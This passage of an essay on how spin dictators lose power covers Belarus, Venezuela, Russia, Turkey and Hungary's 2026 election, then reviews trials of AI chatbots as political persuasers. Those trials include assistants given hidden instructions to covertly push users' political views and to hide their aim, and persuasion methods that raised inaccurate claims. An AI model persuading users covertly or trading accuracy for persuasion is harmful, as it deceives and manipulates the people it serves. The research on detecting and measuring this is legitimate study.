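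The ruling let Morales run legally, but it gave his opponents a grievance that was easy to explain. Even people who had never followed a constitutional case knew that they had voted "no" and that he was running anyway. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that there is no human right to indefinite re-election.

Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus relied on the police to stay in power. Officials gave him 80 percent of the vote in August 2020 and his main opponent, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, 10 percent. Hundreds of thousands of voters had sent photographs of their ballots to an independent website, which found polling stations where the official figures could not be right. Crowds protested in Minsk for months. Police arrested nearly 7,000 people in the first few days and tortured many of them, and Putin announced that he had a reserve force ready to help. Lukashenko remained president,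 and in January 2025 officials gave him 87 percent of the vote.

Venezuela's opposition had even better evidence in July 2024. Each voting machine printed a tally sheet, and party witnesses were entitled to a copy. The electoral council declared that Nicolás Maduro had won with 52 percent but did not publish results by polling station. The opposition collected sheets from more than 80 percent of the machines and put them online. The sheets showed about 7.3 million votes for the opposition's candidate, Edmundo González, and 3.3 million for Maduro. The missing machines held perhaps two million votes, so González would have won even if all of those votes had gone to Maduro.

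Swissinfo compares this effort with Chile's, where Gut thinks the parallel count was crucial in preventing a false result. In Venezuela, the army command sided with Maduro despite the count, the police arrested about 2,000 people, and González fled to Spain. Maduro stayed in power until American forces seized him in January 2026. A parallel count can prove who won, but it changes who governs only if some of the people with weapons are willing to act on it.

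Unlike Pinochet's commanders, Maduro's circle had no safe way to give up power. American prosecutors had charged Maduro with drug trafficking in 2020, so he could lose his freedom along with his office. Lukashenko's opponents were also demanding that he leave immediately. In this small group of cases, rulers accepted defeat when they stood to lose little at first and resisted when they stood to lose everything. This is only a tendency, because Viktor Orbán accepted defeat in April 2026 even though it removed him from office.

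### Russia and Turkey turn to open repression

Putin and Erdoğan cracked down on opponents before they had lost a national vote. Putin jailed Alexei Navalny in January 2021 and banned his organisation that summer. Within two weeks of invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia made spreading "false information" about the armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The government blocked Facebook and forced the best-known independent broadcasters off the air. Police detained about 15,000 people at anti-war protests in just over a month. Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. In the presidential election a month later, officials kept the one anti-war candidate off the ballot and credited Putin with 87 percent of the vote.

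State television has continued to make the case for the war to Russians as repression has grown. But now that people can go to prison for criticising the war, polls are a poorer guide to how many viewers believe what they hear.

In Turkey, the opposition candidate Ekrem İmamoğlu won the mayoralty of Istanbul in March 2019 by about 13,000 votes. The electoral board annulled the result after President Erdoğan's party complained. This turned a narrow defeat for the government into a heavy one, as İmamoğlu won the repeat election by about 800,000 votes. He won again in the 2024 local elections, in which Erdoğan's party came second nationally for the first time.

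On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University cancelled İmamoğlu's degree, and Turkish law requires presidential candidates to have one. Police arrested him the next day, and a court jailed him on corruption charges on the day his party was choosing him as its candidate. The protests that followed were the largest in over a decade, and police detained nearly 2,000 people. In November 2025 prosecutors asked for a sentence of up to 2,352 years.

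Unlike Russia's, Turkey's opposition parties still held most of the big cities and organised legal rallies. The next presidential election is due by 2028, and Erdoğan can stand only if parliament calls it early or changes the constitution. Spin dictators have long prosecuted rivals for corruption, but this becomes open repression when most people can see that the motive is political.

### Was force there all along?

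Guriev and Treisman's theory suggests that open force is a sign that persuasion has failed. Turkey fits this well, since Erdoğan's government jailed İmamoğlu after losing to his party. So does Belarus, where Lukashenko had lost much of the public's support before the police cracked down.

On the other account, rulers could always fall back on force, and persuasion seemed to work because people knew what would happen if it failed. Well over half of Russians approved of Putin when he invaded Ukraine, so a loss of majority support does not explain his turn to harsher repression. He acted before the war could erode that support, and he could do so quickly because he already had the police, prosecutors and compliant courts. A country with little unrest may therefore still have a well-trained riot force that it has not needed to use.

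The backstop account is wrong that every ruler can fall back on force. Fujimori commanded an army and a notorious intelligence service, and he still lost power within about two months of one videotape. Pinochet had used more violence than any of the spin dictators, but he could not get his own police to clear a path for a riot. Morales lost the support of his police before he lost office. Each ruler had counted on force, or could have, but the people who would have had to use it declined.

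A ruler depends on generals and police chiefs to use force for him, and they do so as long as they expect him to survive and fear what would follow him. A lost vote weakens that expectation, which is why Pinochet tried to hide the vote figures from his own junta. Persuasion and force are therefore not fully separate, because a ruler who seems popular finds it easier to get his orders obeyed.

### Defeats missing from the record

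The known defeats are a poor sample of what happens when people turn against a ruler. Elkins and Hudson point out that leaders seldom put a question to voters unless they are fairly sure of the answer. The votes that would have gone worst for them therefore never took place. Each recorded defeat began with a ruler who misjudged his own people, so Chile is a better guide to overconfident dictators than to careful ones.

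Falsified results distort the sample further. Suppose rulers lose ten plebiscites in a hundred and change the count in seven of those ten. The record will show 97 victories and three defeats. Anyone who studies the three will find independent counts and disobedient generals, because without them the rulers would have hidden these defeats too. Those conditions explain why the rulers admitted losing, but they explain little about why people voted against them. The seven hidden defeats would be just as useful for answering that second question.

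The same gap makes it hard to tell in advance what kind of right people have to correct their rulers. Pinochet had promised a fair vote, and until the early hours of 6 October 1988 his promise looked much like a sincere one. Chileans had been told for eight years that they could dismiss him. They learned only by voting "no" that he would try to defy them and that his colleagues would stop him.

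## Hungary 2026: a captured media system loses an election

Before April 2026, Hungarians could not be sure either that Viktor Orbán would leave office if they voted him out. His party, Fidesz, had won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022, so the question had not come up. On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost to Tisza, which had become a serious force only two years earlier, and Orbán conceded by ten o'clock that night. Fidesz still had its newspapers, television channels, money and electoral rules on the day it lost, so the election is a rare test of how much they protected it.

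### Advertising as payment

Fidesz got favourable coverage mostly by paying for it. In *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, Szeidl and Szucs (2017) compared the advertising of Hungary's state-owned firms, such as the national lottery and the utilities, with that of private firms, which have a commercial reason to follow the readers. Under left-wing governments, the two groups divided their spending similarly between the main left-wing and right-wing dailies. Under right-wing governments, the state-owned firms shifted 37 percentage points of their spending to the right-wing paper, *Magyar Nemzet*.

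*Magyar Nemzet* belonged to Lajos Simicska, Orbán's former college roommate. In 2011 a business partner of his bought *Metropol*, a free tabloid. Within a month, *Metropol*'s share of state firms' newspaper advertising rose from 20 to 50 percent, too fast for a change in readership to explain, while its share of private firms' advertising hardly changed. Simicska's group had also bought several billboard companies in 2009, and after Orbán won the 2010 election, their share of state firms' billboard advertising rose from under 30 to over 80 percent. Billboards have no editorial line, so shared values alone cannot explain the government's support. In the 2010 and 2014 campaigns, Fidesz placed much more of its own advertising on these billboards than private firms did, and other parties placed much less.

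In February 2015 Simicska and Orbán fell out. State firms cut the share of newspaper advertising they gave to Simicska's two dailies from 60 to 20 percent, and one of the dailies, *Magyar Nemzet*, began to report government corruption almost as often as its left-wing rival. Origo, one of the two largest news websites, moved in the opposite direction. After investors linked to an ally of Orbán bought it in 2016, it received more state advertising, and the share of its articles about corruption fell by 1.65 percentage points relative to the other large site.

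A media owner might print news that favors the government because he believes it, not because the government pays him. Szeidl and Szucs (2021) used a formal model to separate the two motives and found that both mattered. They also found that state advertising influenced who owned the media, because an outlet was worth more to a loyal investor, who could expect that advertising, than to an independent one.

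The break with Simicska exposed the danger of relying on one accomplice. Vladimiro Montesinos had faced the same danger with each of Peru's television owners. Orbán's government then favoured several investors who had no business ties with one another. In 2018 pro-government owners gave more than 400 outlets to a single body, the Central European Press and Media Foundation. As a foundation, it had no owner who could quarrel with the prime minister. According to Peter Erdelyi of Media Finance Monitor, a newsletter on the economics of news, its outlets mattered most outside Budapest, where people kept their old reading and listening habits for longer.

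### Online reach, electoral rules and courts

As audiences moved online, the governing camp built a second system around Megafon, a centre that supported pro-government influencers. Erdelyi describes their posts as crude and unconvincing to anyone who did not already agree, so they needed paid promotion to reach many people. In the first nine months of 2025, the Fidesz side spent €9.2 million on political ads on Google's and Meta's platforms, 87 percent of all such spending in Hungary.

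Fidesz also rewrote the electoral law. Hungarians elect 106 members of parliament in single-member districts and 93 from party lists, under rules that strongly favour the largest party. In 2014 Fidesz won two thirds of the seats with about 45 percent of the list vote. Election observers from ODIHR (2026), the democracy office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), again pointed out that the law does not explicitly forbid parties from using public office and state resources in their campaigns.

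Fidesz reshaped the courts by similar legal means. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), the government lowered judges' retirement age to 62 in 2011, which forced out senior judges. Two years later, it lifted the age limit for the Constitutional Court so that five judges it preferred could stay.

### A lead that came early

Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, Fidesz won 52, and Mi Hazánk, a far-right party, won the remaining six. Among votes cast in Hungary, Tisza took 55.8 percent of the list vote and Fidesz 36.3 percent, according to a study of the defeat by Political Capital, a Budapest research institute. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that international observers found that voters had a genuine choice and candidates could campaign freely, but that the ruling party's advantages meant the parties did not compete on equal terms.

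Fidesz's own electoral rules made its defeat worse. If parliament had divided its seats in proportion to the list vote, Tisza would have won about 110, a majority but well short of the 133 needed to change the constitution. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, argues that Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, overcame the rigged system by using it against Orbán, who built it. Smaller opposition parties helped by staying out of the race, so the bonus for the largest party went to Tisza.

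Observers have offered at least seven explanations for the result, and the timing of Tisza's rise helps to sort them. Tisza won 30 percent of the vote in the European election of June 2024, three months after Magyar's movement became a party. In December 2025, a poll by the 21 Research Center put it 17 points ahead of Fidesz among decided voters. It won by 19.5 points, so its lead hardly changed in the last four months, even though they included Fidesz's most intense campaigning and the most damaging leaks about the government. Late events may have cancelled each other out or kept the lead from shrinking, but the main causes of Tisza's rise must already have been present by 2025.

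The economy meets that condition. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) describes stagnant growth, high inflation and billions in European Union funds that Brussels had frozen over breaches of the rule of law. In January 2023 prices were more than 25 percent higher than a year earlier, the steepest rise in the EU. Ágnes Urbán, director of the watchdog Mérték Media Monitor, told the fact-checking site Lakmusz (*Experts’ takeaways from the Hungarian election*, 2026) that the analyst Viktor Zsiday had forecast Fidesz's vote quite accurately from economic data. She concludes that researchers like herself may have overestimated propaganda a little.

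One accurate forecast is weak evidence. If Zsiday based it on earlier elections that Fidesz fought with the same media behind it, his formula would already include whatever support those media usually added. Political Capital's researchers object, in a summary for Social Europe (2026), that stagnation and corruption were not new, and that Fidesz had survived them three times by blaming Brussels, migrants and the financier George Soros. But the worst inflation came after the 2022 election, so that was new. A stronger objection is that government benefits did not win voters back, though they had seemed to work before earlier elections. In 2025 the government offered cheap mortgages to first-time buyers, tax exemptions to mothers and an extra month's pension, but Fidesz's support stopped growing by the end of the year.

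Magyar also appeared early enough. A former Fidesz official, he broke with the government in February 2024, just after the president, an Orbán ally, resigned for pardoning a man who had helped cover up child abuse. Fidesz was used to opponents from the left, but Magyar appealed to patriotism as Orbán did, and he campaigned in villages that earlier challengers had neglected. A team at Fidesz headquarters combed through his speeches for something to use against him and found nothing, according to *We were deceiving ourselves* (Telex, 2026), an investigation by the reporting centre Direkt36. In early 2025 the government banned the Budapest Pride march, partly to tempt him into defending it, but he refused to discuss it. In an earlier Direkt36 article, *The situation is tense*, some Fidesz politicians said they saw their younger selves in him.

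In Guriev and Treisman's basic model, one honest message from the informed elite brings down an incompetent ruler. Hungary's independent journalists had published such messages for years without bringing down the government. Magyar's past in Fidesz probably made him more believable to its voters, and he also gave them an alternative to vote for.

He also knew how Fidesz attacked people, and he warned his supporters of smears before they appeared. In experiments, people resisted a misleading message better if someone had warned them about it. Political Capital thinks his warnings may have led some pro-government media to make less use of an alleged sex video involving two Tisza figures. Nobody measured how many votes he kept because of the warnings.

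By June 2025 Hungarians no longer took another Fidesz victory for granted. In a poll by Medián, 42 percent expected Tisza to win and 38 percent expected Fidesz to. More people also thought Magyar would make a competent prime minister (53 percent) than thought Orbán would (44 percent). Experiments in Russia suggest that a ruler who looks less popular becomes less popular, so this change in expectations may have helped Tisza rise. But people also expect a party to win because they see others turning to it, and a poll cannot show how much the expectations caused Tisza's rise and how much they resulted from it.

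### When the advertising stopped

Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025 rather than comply with new European transparency rules. Fidesz's side tried to get round the ban by creating Facebook pages solely to run ads, relaunching ads that the platforms had removed, imitating the look of other opposition parties and disguising political messages as fiction. Political Capital found that these tricks did not make up for the lost advertising.

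Without paid promotion, Fidesz published more than its opponents but attracted less interest. In the last week of the campaign, its politicians posted about two and a half times as much on social media as Tisza's but received 3.5 million fewer reactions. The party had told its constituency chairs to recruit at least 200 online activists each. One chair told Direkt36 that he had met the quota only by enrolling one of his children and his 80-year-old neighbour.

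Urbán says it is hard to overestimate the importance of the advertising ban. She thinks Fidesz would otherwise have spent enormous sums attacking individual Tisza candidates, though she says she has no inside information. The timing suggests that the ban mattered less than she thinks. When Fidesz was still buying 87 percent of political advertising, more Hungarians already expected a Tisza victory than a Fidesz one. In 2024 Fidesz had spent more on online advertising than any other party in Europe and still done worse than it hoped. The ban cannot have started Tisza's rise, though it may have made it harder for Fidesz to recover.

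It also exposed a weakness in the media system. Fidesz could buy a newspaper or withhold advertising from it, but it had to pay for its reach on Facebook and YouTube, and the foreign companies that owned them could stop selling it for reasons that had little to do with Hungary. Erdelyi argues that information spread across thousands of independent voices is harder to capture than a few broadcasters. He adds that this protects people less where a government is willing to block platforms altogether.

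### Fear of war and AI-made videos

Shortly before the 2022 election, Russia invaded neighbouring Ukraine, and Fidesz claimed that only Orbán could keep Hungary out of the war. Péter Krekó, the director of Political Capital, says more than half of voters believed at the time that an opposition government would send Hungarian men to the front. Fidesz returned to the same message in January 2026, after Századvég, a research institute friendly to Fidesz, had found that the war ranked high among people's worries.

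This time the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell, from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, according to the polling institute Policy Solutions. In Political Capital's survey, 78 percent of government supporters accepted the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war, but 62 percent of the whole population rejected it. A week before the election, Serbian authorities reported explosives near a pipeline that carries Russian gas to Hungary. Most undecided voters thought the incident was staged.

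Fear may have fallen partly because a threat loses force if it stays imminent for four years. Urbán thinks Fidesz had also run out of ways to frighten people, because public television had already shown in 2024 which parts of Budapest a nuclear bomb would destroy. Journalists also published leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian leaders, which let Tisza argue that Orbán himself had put the country's independence at risk. The campaign may still have had some effect, since fear might have fallen further without it. But Fidesz needed to win over people who did not already support it, and the polls show little sign that it did.

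Fidesz's side also relied heavily on videos and images made with AI. The most notorious video showed a small girl waiting for her father, and then soldiers executing him. Two Fidesz pages posted it on Facebook, where the posts got 714,000 and 842,000 views. In Political Capital's survey, 73 percent of social media users said they had seen manipulative AI content about politics, and 90 percent of respondents called its use in politics unacceptable.

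The videos reached well beyond Fidesz's supporters. Tisza's supporters were even more likely than average to report seeing AI content (88 percent), perhaps because they were more ready to recognise it as manipulation. Political Capital concludes that the material mostly confirmed what people already thought. Its survey supports this only indirectly, because more than a third of those who saw AI content took it for real, and people who disapprove of fakes in general can still believe a particular one. The better evidence is that Tisza's lead did not shrink. Urbán thinks Fidesz also started too early and with fakes that were too crude. In autumn 2025 its side circulated an obviously false picture of a German politician leading Magyar on a leash, and by spring even people who had never heard of AI had learned to look out for it.

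### A party that believed its own pollsters

Századvég advised the leadership throughout the campaign. In early March it forecast the result in every district, with one optimistic and one pessimistic version.

| | Districts for Fidesz (of 106) | Total seats for Fidesz (of 199) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic forecast | 66 | 103–115 |
| Pessimistic forecast | 54 | 85–95 |
| Result | 10 | 52 |

A few days before the vote, after two officers had publicly accused the government of abusing its power, Orbán ordered another survey. Századvég interviewed people face to face and found Fidesz two points ahead. Party leaders still trusted this figure on election night and believed that independent polls showing a large Tisza lead were an attempt to discredit their victory.

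Theorists of dictatorship have long argued that rulers who control information may end up misinformed about their own country. In Hungary, though, Medián and other independent institutes published accurate polls for months, and Fidesz's leaders could have read them in any critical newspaper. They had spent years telling the public that such institutes were biased, and they seem to have come to believe it. Some respondents may also have misled Századvég. Ésik describes villages where the local party boss controls jobs and people keep their political opinions to themselves. A villager there could well hesitate to tell an interviewer at the door that he was voting against the government.

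Most of this account comes from nearly twenty anonymous insiders, who had reason to blame colleagues and pollsters for the defeat. The published sources also disagree on details. Political Capital lists the Nézőpont Institute among the pollsters that reassured Fidesz, but Direkt36 reports that Nézőpont, although close to the government, had noticed Tisza's growing support.

Better polls might have led Fidesz to talk about hospitals and prices instead of Ukraine, but they might also have led it to use force or fraud. In June 2025 the government shelved a bill that would have crippled independent media and civil society groups, because it feared losing popularity. If its leaders had known they were heading for 52 seats, they would have seen that they had less popularity to protect and more reason to take the risk. Végh, in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, thinks that open repression or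 large-scale fraud would still have been too damaging, because the regime depended on looking democratic and the economy depended on foreign investment.

Orbán may also have thought a defeat would not last. According to one person close to him, he said in 2025 that if he lost, he would watch the football World Cup over the summer and the public would be ready to have him back by autumn. Fidesz's spokesman denied that Orbán had seen losing and soon returning to power as the worst possible outcome. If the story is true, Orbán accepted defeat partly because he underestimated how serious the consequences would be for him.

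### Lost supporters or new voters?

Ésik argues that Orbán kept his base. He says Fidesz got out its vote nearly as well as in 2022, but a wave of people who had seldom voted before outnumbered its supporters. If he is right, propaganda still worked on the people it reached. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, gives vote shares and turnout for both elections, so we can roughly check Ésik's account by calculating how all eligible voters divided.

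| Share of all eligible voters | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for Fidesz | 38% | 30% |
| Voted for the main challenger | 26% | 43% |
| Voted for someone else | 6% | 6% |
| Did not vote | 30% | 21% |

Fidesz lost about a fifth of its support, which is more than Ésik's account suggests. If it had kept its 38 percent and every additional voter had chosen Tisza, Fidesz would still have been about two points ahead. Orbán's campaign manager told party colleagues that Fidesz could have won with the votes it got if turnout had been lower. That is also doubtful, because even if every additional voter chose Tisza, it would still have led by about three points without them. Tisza needed both the former Fidesz voters and the additional voters to win by as much as it did.

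These are net figures, so they do not show how many people changed sides. Some of Fidesz's loss must come from supporters who died, and Végh notes that the party was losing young people. But the loss was so large that many people who had believed Fidesz in 2022, or at least voted for it, probably no longer did.

Urbán and Krekó draw different lessons from the defeat. Urbán thinks researchers paid too much attention to the people propaganda convinced and too little to those it angered, especially young people, whom it drove into politics. Krekó thinks propaganda sustained the regime by getting voters to act on false beliefs, and was surprised at how quickly it lost its "magic" after the pardon scandal. The two views are compatible, because the same broadcasts could keep Fidesz's remaining supporters, lose the doubtful ones and mobilize its opponents, much as Russian television divided Ukrainians.

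Fidesz's four earlier victories are weaker evidence for the power of captured media than they seem. It won the first from opposition, before it had captured any media, and in the other three the electoral rules turned fairly ordinary shares of the vote into two thirds of the seats. The strongest evidence that propaganda worked is from 2022, when Fidesz won 54 percent of the vote during a scare about the war. Even then, people may have accepted the claims about conscription because they already supported Orbán.

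Hungary's election shows that a ruler with this much control over the media can lose. A single case cannot show how much the economy, Magyar or the advertising ban contributed, because all three came into play within a few years in the same country. Hungary also had reader-funded independent outlets, volunteers who watched for vote-buying in poor villages, and platforms beyond the government's control, and a ruler elsewhere might face none of these.

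### The powers Tisza inherited

Magyar took office in May 2026 with a two-thirds majority, enough to rewrite the constitution, as Fidesz had done. His government has closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had set up to pressure civil society groups, and created an agency to recover stolen public assets. In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) judges that the government's intentions are seriously democratic, despite some stumbles.

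Some of the new government's methods resemble its predecessor's. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past terms, which bars Orbán from returning, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). The same month it passed a law removing the heads of the public media, by 145 votes to 39, according to Teraz.sk's *V Maďarsku sa skončilo doterajšie vedenie verejnoprávnych médií* (2026). The government then proposed a constitutional amendment to end the term of the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected. The amendment also set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which would remove the court's president. The public had five days to comment on the proposal. Parliament had approved it by mid-July, the Israeli news site Ynet reported.

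The government argues that it could not wait, and the officials it removed owed their posts to a party that had packed the state with loyalists. Human Rights Watch accepts that the government has a mandate to undo this, but objects to the haste and the lack of due process, and compares the new age limit with the one Fidesz used against judges in 2011. Sadurski also doubts whether using Fidesz's own methods against it is good for democracy. Other countries' experience supports their caution. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, cites research on democracies that fell to an autocrat and then recovered in the past thirty years. Within five years of recovering, 90 percent of them had begun to slide back.

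## AI as persuader and as servant of regimes: trials and deployments

Unlike the AI-made videos in Hungary's campaign, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Researchers have run large randomised trials to measure how much such conversations change political opinions. Governments can also use AI less directly, by influencing the text that chatbots learn from and by giving machines the work of officials and newsreaders they do not trust.

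### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that had been told to argue for it, and then rated it again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was the strongest persuader, raising agreement by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In the first experiment, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

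Bigger models persuaded people slightly better, with ten times the computing power adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model responds, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The researchers also trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, a small, freely available model wrote at least twelve replies and the second model chose one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government could therefore build a strong persuader without owning one of the largest models or keeping a file on every citizen.

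Giving people many facts was the most persuasive of eight styles of argument. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did less well.

### More claims, more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system check more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims, and it rated 81 percent of them accurate. On a sample of the claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move people by 16 points, with 30 percent of its claims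 inaccurate.

Falsehoods did not seem to account for the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, as saying, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Perhaps a model runs out of good claims when it has to produce more and more of them.

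Rand also worked on a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, that tested chatbots during election campaigns. In 2024, they assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, the shift was about 10 points. Rand told Scientific American that the findings contradict the common view that people's political opinions are extremely hard to change.

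The effect may have been smaller in America because opinions of Trump were already so settled. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so it is unclear how well the results apply to real politics. The models date from the first half of 2025 at the latest.

### Against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled people. Participants exchanged typed messages about a British policy issue without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

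| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coached debaters, who had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, improved so little that the change could be due to chance. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers slowed it down. Normally it wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits in place, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

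People were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the partner had lied. An audience like this cannot correct for a source's errors the way formal models of rational citizens assume.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI had also been much better than canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

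### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People in these trials had agreed to discuss a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

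Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely enough to distinguish from chance. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for paying everyone $1,500 a month. A one-point shift would have been far too small to prevent Fidesz's defeat in 2026.

The assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But lack of opportunity explains only part of the result, and a passing remark also seems to be much weaker than a sustained argument. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden arguments moved the people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than the open conversation did. People whose habits gave the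 assistant more than twice as many openings were no more persuaded than others, and the effect did not clearly grow over the eight weeks.

Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed users harder would risk losing them, much as a state broadcaster loses viewers when its news becomes too slanted. Hidden persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could look for it by repeatedly sending the same questions.

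The instructions were deliberately mild, however, and the models had no special training in persuasion. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which was told to present social media favourably. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore be moderately persuasive when the relevant subject comes up. An official assistant that people consult about taxes, hospitals and pensions would have many more chances to defend the government than this one had for discussing basic income.

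### Warnings and rival voices

Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this kind of label on 1,500 British adults who talked to a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. The label probably didn't reduce the effect because nearly everyone already knew the chatbot was an AI. In a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, opinion moved by only 6.3 points.

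A warning does not always help. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations about conspiracy theories and found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. This may be because the warning did not accuse the AI of hiding anything, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned that the AI had been ordered to do so. Evidence against a conspiracy theory may also stay more persuasive after a warning than a one-sided case for a policy does. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

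In real politics, opponents would issue warnings and deploy their own chatbots. None of these trials had rival AIs argue opposite sides to the same person. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots for both candidates, but each voter talked to only one. The closest evidence comes from *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), in which ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased. A ruler's critics might therefore make his chatbot less persuasive by convincing people that it is partisan, even without refuting what it says.

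### Stronger models and persuaders with power

Much stronger models now exist than those in these trials, but they may not be proportionally more persuasive. The models that competed against debaters in 2025 and 2026 moved opinion by about 13 points, only slightly more than the March 2025 GPT-4o did in the earlier study, although the issues were different. Velez and colleagues cite Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

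Repeated conversations might increase an AI's influence more than greater ability would. Suppose one conversation a month moves someone by 10 points, and 40 percent of any shift lasts until the next month. The total shift would be 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and would level off just below 17. If 80 percent lasted, it would approach 50. This assumes that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has tested. The eight-week trial gives some reason to doubt it, though that trial tested only brief remarks.

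No trial has tested a persuader that also runs the government and controls what information people get for years. The chatbots in these experiments could not raise a pension, close a newspaper or choose the evening news, and people could check what they heard against independent sources. A persuader with those powers might be more persuasive because everything else people heard would agree with it. Or it might be less persuasive because people would blame it for high prices and poor hospitals, as many Hungarians blamed Orbán.

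### State media in the training data

A government can influence chatbots it does not own, because language models learn from huge collections of web pages and state media publish a great deal that is free to copy. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large public training datasets and found 118 million state media articles. They distinguished outlets whose content a government controls from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

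| Language | State media's share of all pages | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

The shares are high mainly where little else is online. In Russian and Chinese, state media publish far more but make up only 1.0 and 0.2 percent of pages. Some "controlled" outlets belong to countries that are not autocracies. The American broadcaster Voice of America has been in the category since 2025. Hungary supplied 1.5 million of the non-English articles, the seventh most of any country, all from outlets classed as controlled. Those articles remain in the collection although Fidesz has lost power.

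Among English-language state media pages, the controlled outlets' share rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The latest part of the rise happened mostly because independent publishers had begun to block the programs that collect web pages. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025, so the rise is less alarming than it sounds. Still, when reputable publishers withdraw their work, propaganda makes up a larger share of what remains.

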